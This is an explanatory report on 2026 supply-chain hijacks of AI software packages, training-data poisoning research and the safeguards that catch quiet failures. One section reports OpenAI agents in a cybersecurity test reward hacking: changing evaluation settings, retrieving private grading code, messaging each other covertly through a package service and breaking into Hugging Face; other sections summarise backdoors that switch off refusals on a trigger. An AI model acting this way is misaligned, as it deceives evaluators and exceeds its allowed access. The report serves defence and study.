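The case shows how far the effects of one compromised tool can spread. A fault in the security scanner Trivy gave attackers access to LiteLLM. LiteLLM was the reported route into Mercor, a supplier that held information about the leading AI companies. Those companies could have searched a complete list of their own dependencies and found neither Trivy nor LiteLLM, because the exposure came through Mercor.

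### PyTorch Lightning and Mistral

PyTorch Lightning is a package that organises the code for training a model. On 30 April 2026 its developers announced that two versions on PyPI contained code that appeared to collect credentials. They had quarantined those versions and replaced their own release credentials, and they told users to replace every credential that might have been exposed and rebuild the affected systems. The security database OSV reproduces their advisory in *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026).

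The PyTorch Lightning hijacking is the least well explained of the 2026 cases. When the developers last updated the advisory on 12 May, they were still investigating how the attackers got in. The advisory leaves out how long the hijacked versions were available and who found them. Of the packages hijacked that year, PyTorch Lightning is the most directly involved in training. It runs on the same machines as the training data and the unfinished model, and malicious code inside it could generally read or change any file that the user could.

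Less than two weeks later, on 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the official Python package of Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its users were safe this time, because LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't install Mistral's package.

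### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. They separated its steps, began signing their server images so that users could check where an image came from, and planned to stop using long-lived publishing credentials. In October, attackers took over the new process.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to the system LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The developers noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the agent system.

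The system held a GitHub token so that the agents there could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had far broader permissions than the agents needed. The attacker could use it to control all of the organisation's repositories. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers with maintainer access to the code.

One more safeguard should have stopped the release. Normally an engineer had to start it, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. But the developers had temporarily relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

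The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it 26 minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, about 1 hour and 43 minutes after it appeared. In March the first report had taken three times as long. The time between report and quarantine hadn't improved, at 77 minutes compared with 72 in March.

The code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, which let the attackers run other programs on victims' machines. LiteLLM acknowledges that its release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature shows which process produced a release, so it doesn't protect users if an attacker controls that process.

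### Microsoft's agent-framework

The most recent case involves agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, which has nearly 200,000 downloads a month. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that an attacker published a malicious version at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and another 33 minutes later. Both were unavailable by about 21:30.

The hijacked package is small and mainly installs the other parts of the framework. Microsoft found that those parts were untouched, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). The malicious versions still installed the genuine core of the framework, so users' applications kept working and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

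Security companies noticed the attack quickly. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) describes how researchers at OX Security were still studying the first malicious version when it disappeared and a second one replaced it. Someone had removed the first version, but the attacker could still publish new ones.

The code looked for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, GitHub, OpenAI and Hugging Face, among others. It was particularly suited to automated build systems, which often hold the credentials for publishing software. The damage may have been limited because the code sent everything it found to a free message-collecting service that accepted at most 100 messages. Read confirmed that the service had captured no more than 50, though one message could contain many working credentials. The code also tried to obtain new Azure tokens as well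 as copy existing ones, but KBY Technologies reports that another company, StepSecurity, couldn't confirm that it had obtained any new ones.

How the attacker published the releases is still unknown. The malicious code wasn't in the main branch of the project's repository, and the releases lacked files that normally accompany genuine ones, which suggests that someone built them elsewhere and uploaded them directly. Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen token to hijack another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read found no link between the two incidents. On 25 November Microsoft confirmed that the releases were unauthorised. It had closed the framework's repository as a precaution and gave no date for reopening it.

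### Does neglect lead to hijacks?

Actively maintained packages can also be hijacked. Microsoft (2026) published at least ten articles about its framework between the end of July and early November, and had released a genuine version five days before the attack. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 in March to 1.107 in October. PyTorch Lightning's developers had enough staff to issue an advisory, replace their credentials and begin an investigation.

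Active maintenance created some of the openings for attackers. LiteLLM's developers ran a security scanner that exposed their credentials, and a neglected project might not have run one. In October they had weakened their approval rule to publish more fixes. A package like word2number, which has had no release since 2017, probably has no automated release process for attackers to exploit.

The 2026 cases are too few to show that neglect is harmless. In Nesbitt's count, 8.1% of the repositories behind PyPI's critical packages were dead. If attackers hijacked dead projects as often as others, the chance that none of three victims was dead would be 78%. If they hijacked dead projects three times as often, the chance would still be 49%. Security companies also watch popular packages more closely, so hijacks of obscure ones may be missing from the record.

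Two older cases from outside AI show how neglect can help attackers. The first is xz, the compression tool in which a trusted newcomer planted a backdoor. In 2022, accounts that may have belonged to the attackers complained about the project's slow pace and urged its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, to add another. He replied that he had limited capacity and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A company with a paid team could have ignored the complaints or assigned someone to help, but Collin had little choice except to accept a volunteer's help. The malicious release came out in February 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor five weeks later while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

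The second is ctx, a small Python package whose author had released nothing since 2014. The author's PyPI account used an email address on a private domain whose registration had lapsed. In May 2022 someone else registered the domain and gained control of the email address and then the PyPI account, without having to steal a credential from the author. They published versions that copied the settings of users' systems, where people often store passwords and keys. An active maintainer would probably have noticed that email had stopped arriving.

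The two cases lasted much longer than the recent attacks on active AI projects:

| Package | Condition of the project | Time until removal or public warning |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, 2026 | Active, with a company team | About 55 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Active, with a company team | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Active, with a company team | 2 hours 32 minutes |
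| ctx, 2022 | No release for over seven years | 10 days |
| xz, 2024 | One overworked maintainer and an impostor | 34 days |

Neglect explains only part of this difference. The xz backdoor was unusually well hidden, and PyPI didn't introduce its button for reporting malware until 2024. The impostor package in PyTorch's nightly builds lasted about five days even though PyTorch had a large team, perhaps because it appeared on Christmas Day.

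Neglect probably matters most after someone discovers a hijack. In March, LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, hired Google's security company Mandiant, and checked the previous 20 versions with another firm, Veria Labs. They published a clean new version six days after the attack. If attackers hijacked a package that nobody maintained, PyPI's staff could still remove the malicious version, but no one would be responsible for finding out how the attackers got in, checking older releases, or publishing a repaired one. Users would have to do this work themselves or find a replacement.

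### What the attackers wanted

In every 2026 case where investigators have described the malicious code, it was designed to steal credentials. Investigators haven't reported any hijacker altering a model, a training set or a test score. The two main exceptions to the pattern of theft are Ultralytics, where the attacker wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and xz, where the attacker wanted a hidden way into servers.

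Stolen credentials are useful to criminals no matter what the victim works on. Criminals can sell them, use them to steal data for extortion, or use them to hijack another package and collect more credentials, a cycle that PyPI describes in its report. But a false benchmark score is useful only to someone who cares about that particular model.

However, the absence of reported changes is limited evidence that none occurred, because investigators usually examine what the malicious code does on a victim's machine and can't follow every credential it takes. The code in agent-framework searched for Hugging Face tokens, and a token with permission to edit a dataset would let a thief change the examples in it. The October version of LiteLLM also let attackers run programs of their choice. Nobody has reported that attackers used this access to interfere with a model, but to find out, each victim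 would have to compare its data, code and results with copies from before the attack.

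## Could tampering change training data or test results unnoticed?

Researchers have shown in experiments that a small amount of tampering can change how a model behaves without causing an error. Evidence from real incidents is much more limited. In the closest public case involving test results, AI agents that OpenAI was testing changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

### Code that weakens a model

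The credential-stealing packages of 2026 did things that security tools look for, such as sending data to a stranger's server. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, asked whether a dependency could harm a model without doing anything of the kind. (This is a different Gao from the one who mapped the TensorFlow and PyTorch supply chains.)

The researchers assumed that an attacker could get code into one dependency of an AI service, and that the service already had defences against ordinary supply-chain attacks and common attacks on models. They wrote short examples of innocuous-looking code. The examples work because Python doesn't isolate a program's packages from one another, so even a minor dependency can affect how the model runs. Some make the model give a chosen answer to certain inputs. Others disable a protection, such as a filter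 for harmful requests or a check for attempts to copy the model. One example leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the tampering.

These demonstrations did not attack working services. Gao and colleagues argue that existing scanners would miss such code because the scanners look for suspicious system calls and network traffic. They base this on how the tools work and don't support it with a detection rate for either scanners or human reviewers. A reviewer who knew to look for packages altering one another might do fairly well, since this is rare, but would have a lot of code to review. Hugging Face's transformers library had 305 direct and transitive dependencies when the researchers counted, while requests, a common package for fetching web pages, had 14.

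The researchers also studied whether developers discuss such risks. They collected 549,635 issues and proposed changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects and had two OpenAI models search them for any mention of safeguards against supply-chain attacks. Such mentions appeared in 1.83% of those from TensorFlow, 1.40% from PyTorch and 0.87% from Keras, another framework. The true shares are probably about a fifth lower, because a manual check of 200 proposed changes found that the models had flagged some irrelevant ones.

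Developers discussed pinning dependencies at least ten times in 21 of the 50 projects, usually because they wanted reproducible results. Only two projects discussed a vetting process that often, and none discussed registering package names in advance that often, although an unreserved name had allowed an impostor package into PyTorch's nightly builds in 2022. PyTorch's maintainers also rejected two proposals to improve security by removing optional dependencies, because they saw little value in the change.

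Fifty popular Linux projects had similar shares, so AI developers don't seem unusually careless. The survey is only indirect evidence about whether anyone would notice a tampered package, because projects can use a safeguard without discussing it publicly.

### Images that could change after collection

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Each team that uses one downloads the images itself, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Whoever controls a website at that point decides what the team receives from it, and the download finishes normally even if the images have changed.

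Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. Each included images from websites whose domain registration had lapsed. They estimated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of lapsed domains. Spending $1,000 would have given control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed.

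Datasets built from snapshots have a related weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves the false text for everyone who trains on it.

At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. The check also rejects images that their owners have only resized. The prices date from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how exposed today's datasets are.

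### The 250-document result

For years, larger training sets seemed harder to corrupt. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 altered training documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after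 a certain phrase and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. The researchers measured how much the phrase raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

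Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, an existing model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was adapted to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. A safety test that didn't include the trigger would have shown the model refusing harmful requests, as it should.

The main experiment used a simple backdoor and fairly small models. Its largest training set had 260 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for the smaller Olmo 3 model. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, so the study doesn't show how many would have survived a developer's quality filters and deduplicator. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, but the rate varied, and Souly and colleagues couldn't establish why.

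The result also applies only to behaviour linked to a trigger. Ordinary training text probably does little to counteract such a link, because the trigger hardly ever appears in it. But that text contains many correct examples of general skills such as arithmetic, so the study gives no reason to think that 250 documents could noticeably lower a mathematics score.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

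OpenAI says that on 19 July five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). They built on what other agents had done during earlier cybersecurity tests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' wider activity came to light on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with an internal service that supplies software packages to test machines. Investigators began stopping the evaluation, and the next day they linked the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. No suspicious score is reported to have prompted OpenAI's investigation.

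There had been earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others through the package service, which the rules of the test didn't allow. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the same cybersecurity evaluation, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The July alert came nearly ten weeks after the first agent left a message.

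An agent had also replaced a trusted copy of a benchmark's software in the package service with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test used the altered version.

OpenAI's investigators could read records of the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, while a company investigating a human intruder usually has only the traces left on its machines.

### Four conditions for unnoticed corruption

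An intruder can corrupt a model or a test result unnoticed only if they have access to the pipeline, their change lasts long enough to matter, its effect is too small to stand out, and nobody independently repeats the work.

Access is probably the easiest condition to meet. The hijacked packages of 2026 let strangers run code on many organisations' machines. However, an attacker who compromises a public package may not reach a particular company's training run. A team that has pinned its dependencies won't receive a malicious new version, and large developers keep private copies of their data.

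Making a change last is harder. Registry staff removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework within about two and a half hours, while a large training run takes weeks. An ordinary update can also overwrite a change or break it, just as NumPy 2 broke fastText. But an evaluation may finish in hours, and removing a bad package doesn't repair a dataset or model that it has already altered. Neglected packages get fewer updates that could undo a change, but a new release of a package like word2number, after more than nine years without one, might attract attention.

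Small effects on scores are easy to miss because honest retests typically differ from published scores by about two points, as the dQwen3.5 developers found. If a model scores about 77% on a test and each run uses new questions, telling a real two-point change from chance takes about 3,500 questions per run, enough to make the gap twice its standard error. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. Re-scoring saved replies avoids this problem.

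Small changes to test results are harder to notice but also less useful to an intruder. A two-point change in a score matters if two models are nearly tied or a model is close to a safety limit, but otherwise it changes few decisions. This trade-off doesn't apply to a backdoor, which can have a large effect when its trigger appears and none on ordinary tests.

Public benchmark scores are better protected from unnoticed tampering than training data or private test results, because independent groups often rerun public benchmarks. Reruns such as Epoch AI's can expose a corrupted score, provided they don't use the same corrupted component. Teams rarely repeat a training run to check it, because few can afford to, and outsiders can't repeat a company's private safety tests.

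All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in half of all attempts, independently of the others, one attempt in 16 would meet them all. But the conditions are probably linked. If nobody reviews changes to a component, an intruder can more easily both get in and stay unnoticed.

### Who would gain from a false result?

Most criminals would do better to steal credentials than to tamper with training data or test results, because stolen credentials are useful whatever the victim works on. Tampering would require them to understand a particular pipeline and then find a way to profit from the altered model or score.

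Routine checks also make tampering less attractive, because they can reveal it even if nobody suspects it. To find unexpected behaviour, developers compare new models with old ones, run several tests and have people read some of the replies. The comparison that exposed SmolLM3's repeated seed could also have exposed sabotage with a similar effect.

But some people have motives other than money. Gao and colleagues mention that an insider caused a 2024 incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An employee may have a grievance or a personal interest in a result, and already has some of the access an outsider would need.

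According to OpenAI, a main cause of the July incident involving its agents was reward hacking, in which a model completes a task in an unintended way to get a higher reward. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group.

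Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They continued their attack on Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked whether a model had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra work couldn't improve their scores. Without that check, an agent could have passed a test of hacking skill by cheating, even if nobody had tampered with the grader.

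The argument that theft pays better therefore applies to human criminals but not to agents that benefit directly from a higher score. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, and that training had reinforced them. Developers who test such agents have to consider tampering by the agents themselves as well as by outsiders.

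### How much does the lack of known cases prove?

Investigators of the 2026 package hijacks haven't reported any altered model, dataset or score. How reassuring this is depends on how often such tampering would come to light. If there have been *n* cases and each has a probability *d* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that the public knows of none is

(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

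For five cases, the results are:

| Chance that each case becomes public | Chance that none of the five is known |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 5% | 77% |

The lack of reports would be strong evidence against five hidden cases if half of all cases became public, but weak evidence if only one in ten did.

Nobody knows the value of *d*. Researchers discovered several of the 2026 hijacks within an hour or two, but those packages contained code to steal credentials, which security companies look for. Code that changed a score wouldn't need to contact another computer. Accidental faults may be a better guide to *d* because they also change results without raising an error. The averaging mistake in gradient accumulation and the weakness with tables in DataComp-LM's model each lasted for years, although nobody was trying to hide them.

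A company may also discover tampering and say nothing, or take a long time to publish the details. Mowshowitz wrote in mid-November that the extent of what happened at OpenAI on 19 July was finally known.

Poor detection isn't evidence that hidden cases exist, though. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that five cases have occurred and a 90% chance that none has. The lack of reports should reduce the 10% to about 0.3% if *d* is 50%, but only to about 6% if *d* is 10%. In the second case, the estimate still depends mostly on how likely tampering seemed initially.

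## What catches quiet failures and tampering?

Pinning, waiting periods and signed build records help protect against hijacked releases by controlling which files reach a pipeline. Developers can also check the pipeline's results by running known-answer tests, comparing them with a second implementation and reading samples, which helps catch ordinary mistakes in genuine code.

### File hashes

A version pin such as "lm-eval 0.4.12" specifies which release to fetch, but the installer still receives whatever files the registry sends. According to Debian's copy of the documentation for pip, Python's standard installer, such a pin is safe only if the registry doesn't let a package change without a new version number. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file.

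Until July 2026, however, PyPI let maintainers add files to an old release, for example to support a new version of Python. Someone who stole publishing rights could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years, and some users who had pinned that version would have installed it. PyPI knows of no such attack, and it now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. The rule should inconvenience few developers. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

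File hashes protect users without relying on the registry's rules. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the hash. Developers store the hash of each file beside its pinned version. The installer recalculates the hash after downloading the file and stops if it doesn't match the stored one.

pip's *Secure installs* page describes this check as all-or-nothing. If one package has a hash, then by default every package, including transitive dependencies, needs an exact version and a hash, because an attacker could otherwise use whichever package lacked one. The hashes also have to come from the user's own file. PyPI sends a hash with each download, but this detects only damaged downloads, since an attacker who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too.

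Hash checking would have protected any team that had made its lock file before the attack from the malicious March version of LiteLLM. A team that made its lock file during the attack could have recorded the malicious file's hash and kept installing that file for as long as it was available. Hashes in a lock file also don't cover hosted services or datasets that a program downloads when it runs.

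### What pinning preserves

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that its code was right to begin with. Pinning a version keeps out later malicious updates, but it also keeps out bug fixes. A team that had pinned its training library before October 2024 kept the gradient accumulation mistake after the developers had corrected it. A team that always installed the newest version got the correction, but the same practice would have installed the malicious LiteLLM release.

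*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) estimates the benefits and drawbacks of pinning in npm. It takes a large sample of packages and GitHub projects as they stood in September 2022, makes a second version of each with every direct dependency pinned, and simulates installing both versions at five points over the next year. With pinning, the average number of dependencies with known security flaws rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 5.96 to 8.78. The simulation assumed that nobody updated the pins during the year, so a team that reviewed them every month would do better.

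The benefit was smaller than the researchers expected, because pinning direct dependencies leaves the transitive ones free to change. He and colleagues counted the links in each dependency graph that would accept a new release automatically. In their statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of this count by about

−0.519 + 0.084 ln(*n*)

where *n* is the number of packages in the graph. With 50 packages, pinning removes about 17% of these links. With 2,000 packages it adds about 13%. The effect changes direction at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at or above that size. The increase probably occurs because npm can install several versions of a package side by side. Pinning makes this more common, and each extra version brings dependencies of its own.

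A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so this reversal may not occur in AI pipelines. The researchers also didn't test complete lock files, which pin transitive dependencies too. Their title is therefore too strong as advice to someone running an evaluation, but the drawback they measured also applies to lock files, which preserve old flaws until somebody updates them.

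He and colleagues suggest that a few maintainers could do this work for everyone. In another simulation, the maintainers of 100 important npm packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update, which reduced the average spread of a malicious release by nearly 30%. The reduction was up to 75% if npm let packages pass their complete lists of pinned dependencies on to users. The simulation assumed that these maintainers would review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one, which many volunteers could not do.

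### Waiting before updating

A waiting period, or cooldown, is a compromise between pinning and automatic updates. The installer ignores any release younger than a chosen number of days, giving others time to discover a hijack. PyPI recommends cooldowns in its report on LiteLLM and uses three days as its example. Three days is also the default for routine updates in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*.

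Waiting three days would have been more than enough to avoid the LiteLLM and agent-framework hijacks, which all ended within three hours. But even a week would have been too short to avoid the ctx and xz hijacks. Both projects had little or no maintenance, so waiting may help least with neglected packages, although two cases are weak evidence.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install a release depend on others to install it first and discover any problems. The March attack on LiteLLM partly supports this, since the malicious code drew attention when it crashed a researcher's computer. But security companies also scan new releases without using them in their own products. A researcher at one such company, Upwind, quickly reported the October version of LiteLLM, and PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx because trusted researchers had reported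 it. Waiting should keep working if these companies keep scanning, at least against the kinds of code they look for.

A waiting period does little against quiet failures. Datadog points out that unintentional flaws in already published versions will pass any waiting period. Waiting can also delay repairs. Dependabot exempts security updates, but a correction to a scorer isn't a security update, so it is delayed like any other update. A few days' delay matters little unless an evaluation is about to start.

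*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how many popular projects had chosen a waiting period for updates before a three-day wait became the default. Of 1,462 active projects with a valid Dependabot configuration, 135 (9%) adopted a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026, most often seven days, and none had dropped it completely by the end of that period. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic checking tool, which suggests that good defaults matter. The study did not measure whether waiting protected projects, so the case for it still rests mainly on how quickly past hijacks were discovered.

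### Signed build records

A signed build record, or attestation, shows where a package file came from. According to PyPI's documentation, it links the file's hash to an identity, such as a particular automated workflow on GitHub. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* adds that a record can include the repository, the exact version of the code and details of how the workflow built the file.

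These records can expose a release that somebody uploaded outside the normal build process, as the attackers did with LiteLLM in March. If LiteLLM had routinely published these records, users who required one from its official workflow could have rejected the malicious versions.

The records don't help if the attacker controls the official workflow, as in LiteLLM's October hijack and the May 2026 campaign that reached Mistral's package. That campaign included 84 malicious files from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and all of them had valid records. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software, explains that the records correctly named the repository and workflow because the malicious code was running inside that workflow.

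npm's built-in records meet level 2 of SLSA's standard. That level confirms the source and the build system but doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. SLSA argues that level 3, which does require isolation, would have blocked the route used against TanStack. A simpler check, an alert for releases from failed workflow runs, could also have revealed the attack within minutes, because both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure".

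An independent group can also build the package from the same source code on its own machines and compare the result with the published package. A difference can reveal tampering during the original build. This works only if the build normally produces identical files each time, and it can't detect a mistake or malicious change in the source code.

Small, old packages benefit least from these records, which PyPI introduced in 2024. The latest releases of word2number, langdetect, rouge-score and sqlitedict all date from 2022 or earlier. At the launch, just over 5% of the 360 most-used projects were publishing records, according to Sigstore, which provides the signing technology. The share has probably grown since. The records also help only if users check them, and pip doesn't check for tampering at the registry by default.

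### Tests with known answers

A known-answer test runs a component on an input whose correct output the developers already know. For a mathematics scorer, they could store the replies that the Open LLM Leaderboard's scorer mishandled, such as a boxed 5 followed by "cars". The set also needs wrong answers, because a scorer that accepts everything would pass a test containing only correct ones. Testing the whole chain is safer than testing each part separately. A deliberately broken script would have exposed the harness that recorded failures as successes, provided the test checked the final database entry.

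To test a tokenizer, developers store a few texts with the token numbers it should produce. Useful examples include accented letters, indented code and the marker that tells a model where a text starts. Ollama added an extra start marker, which lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K. Gu and colleagues found that a missing start marker in vLLM lowered Gemma 3's score on the same test. Comparing the tokenizer's output with the stored numbers would reveal either fault almost immediately, while a low benchmark score could have many causes.

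The same method works for hosted scorers. A team can save a set of texts with their original scores and rescore the texts before each evaluation. A few hundred varied texts would probably be enough to notice a change as large as the one Pozzobon and colleagues found in Perspective.

These tests are easy to run, but they catch only the mistakes someone thought to include. A test would have needed a reply containing the pronoun "I" to catch the scorer that treated that word as an answer. Teams can add an example of each fault they discover so that the tests catch it if it returns, and they need new examples as models' writing style changes.

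EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, published with notes for earlier versions, give examples of what such tests could catch. A change to the rules for reading answers raised the Orca 2 model's score from 0% to 42% on one version of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A similar change raised a score on the English part of MGSM, a multilingual arithmetic test, from 0% to 50%. A score of zero is suspicious, but a parser that misread only one answer in ten could easily have escaped notice. EleutherAI had also added an option in version 0.2.0 to run integrity tests when an evaluation starts.

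### Task versions in the evaluation harness

Repairing a test makes its new scores hard to compare with the old ones. lm-eval therefore gives each test, or "task", a version number that the developers can raise after a change. For example, they raised the number for BIG-Bench Hard after fixing a fault in it. In the release notes for lm-eval 0.2.0, the developers remind users to always report task versions, so that readers can tell when two scores come from different versions of a test.

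A task's version number doesn't cover the rest of the harness, so readers need the harness version too. In lm-eval 0.4.0, a bug affecting stop sequences (text that marks where a reply ends) sometimes made the harness cut replies off too early when it ran models with Hugging Face's software. A model that explained its reasoning first could be marked wrong because its answer never reached the scorer. Version 0.4.1 fixed the bug, but many tasks shared the faulty code, so a task could have the same version number before and after the fix.

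Another fault caused lm-eval versions before 0.4.2 to overstate standard errors for groups of tests such as MMLU. The scores were unaffected, but a reader could have dismissed a real difference between two models as chance.

The 0.4.0 bug shows the conflict between pinning and updating. A team that pinned that version to keep its results comparable also kept the shortened replies, while a team that updated automatically got the fix, but its scores could change mid-project. A reasonable solution is to pin the harness but update it on a schedule, run known-answer tests on the old and new versions, and repeat a few earlier evaluations. If only the scorer has changed, the team can re-score saved replies, but the 0.4.0 bug damaged the replies, so the team would have to generate them again.

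### A second implementation and Ekka

A second implementation is a separately written program that does the same job. If the two programs give different results, at least one has a fault or they follow different conventions. Hugging Face compared programs this way when it ran LLaMA through three MMLU programs. The comparison takes extra computing time and can't reveal a fault that both programs share, such as the averaging mistake found in several training libraries.

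Noticing a difference is often much easier than explaining it. Gu and colleagues built Ekka, released in June 2026, to find the causes of silent errors in the software that runs models. They first studied the 70 resolved faults they had collected from vLLM and SGLang, another serving framework. They traced 30.6% to the framework's general code, 25.5% to the code or settings for particular models, 24.5% to low-level routines for calculations on the GPU, and 19.4% to rounding. In about half the cases, developers had looked for the cause by comparing the framework with another.

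Ekka automates that comparison. It runs the same prompts through the suspect framework and a trusted reference, usually Hugging Face's transformers library. A language model matches the corresponding components, which may have different names and layouts, and writes code to line up their intermediate results. Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each component:

*R* = ‖*T* − *F*‖ / (‖*L* − *F*‖ + *ε*)

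*T* is the suspect framework's output, *L* is the reference's output at the same low numerical precision, and *F* is the reference's output at full precision. The double bars denote the overall size of a difference, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *T* differs from *F* only because of ordinary rounding, *R* should be close to 1. Ekka looks for the first component after which *R* stays above 1.5. In the researchers' tests, about 99% of correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less, while the faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000.

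The failure in Rory's sandwich order came from a "sliding window", which limits a layer of the model to nearby tokens. Gemma 3 uses it in only some layers, but vLLM applied it to all of them. Every component ran without an error, so the developers had no message to help them find the cause.

The researchers tested Ekka on 17 real faults. It identified the faulty component 80% of the time on the first attempt and 88% within five attempts. Each attempt could list three possible components, so a developer still has to check a shortlist. Two general-purpose coding agents did worse. Ekka also diagnosed four faults that were still unresolved, one of which is also among the 17, and the frameworks' developers confirmed its findings. A diagnosis costs about $30, which is little compared with the cost of months of a developer's time.

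The test cases were probably easier than average to diagnose. Of the original 70 faults, 36 were in model code or GPU routines, the kinds Ekka is designed for. The researchers left out 24 of those 36 because they needed special hardware, very large models or unusual conditions. Ekka is also less suited to faults that depend on how a framework handles many requests at once. More importantly, someone has to suspect an error before using Ekka. The study tested how well it explains known faults and did not test whether it would discover new ones during routine use.

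### Reading the inputs and outputs

Reading exact prompts and replies, as Gringras did in the agent follow-up, can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. A person who read a single BBQ prompt could have seen that the answer options were missing.

Readers need to see the text the model received, because the dataset file still contained the options. lm-eval can save both prompts and replies. For training data, they should compare the extracted text with the original web page, since they can't tell from the extracted text alone that a table was deleted.

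The number of examples to read depends on how common the fault is. If it affects a share *p* of the records and the reader always recognises it, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

randomly chosen records. That is 29 records for a fault that affects 10% of them, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Reading thirty records takes less than an hour and should reveal most of the large faults, but rare ones need automatic checks. Some faults also leave nothing to see in any single record, such as a repeated random seed.

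The next table applies the six safeguards to four kinds of failure: the parser that read "I" as an answer, the dropped field (the missing BBQ options), the hijack (LiteLLM in March), and the hosted scorer (Perspective). The entries are based on how each failure worked.

| Safeguard | Misreading parser | Dropped answer field | Hijacked release | Changed hosted scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with hashes | No | No | Yes, if the lock file is older than the attack | No |
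| Waiting three days | No | No | Yes | No |
| Signed build record | No | No | Yes, if users require one | No |
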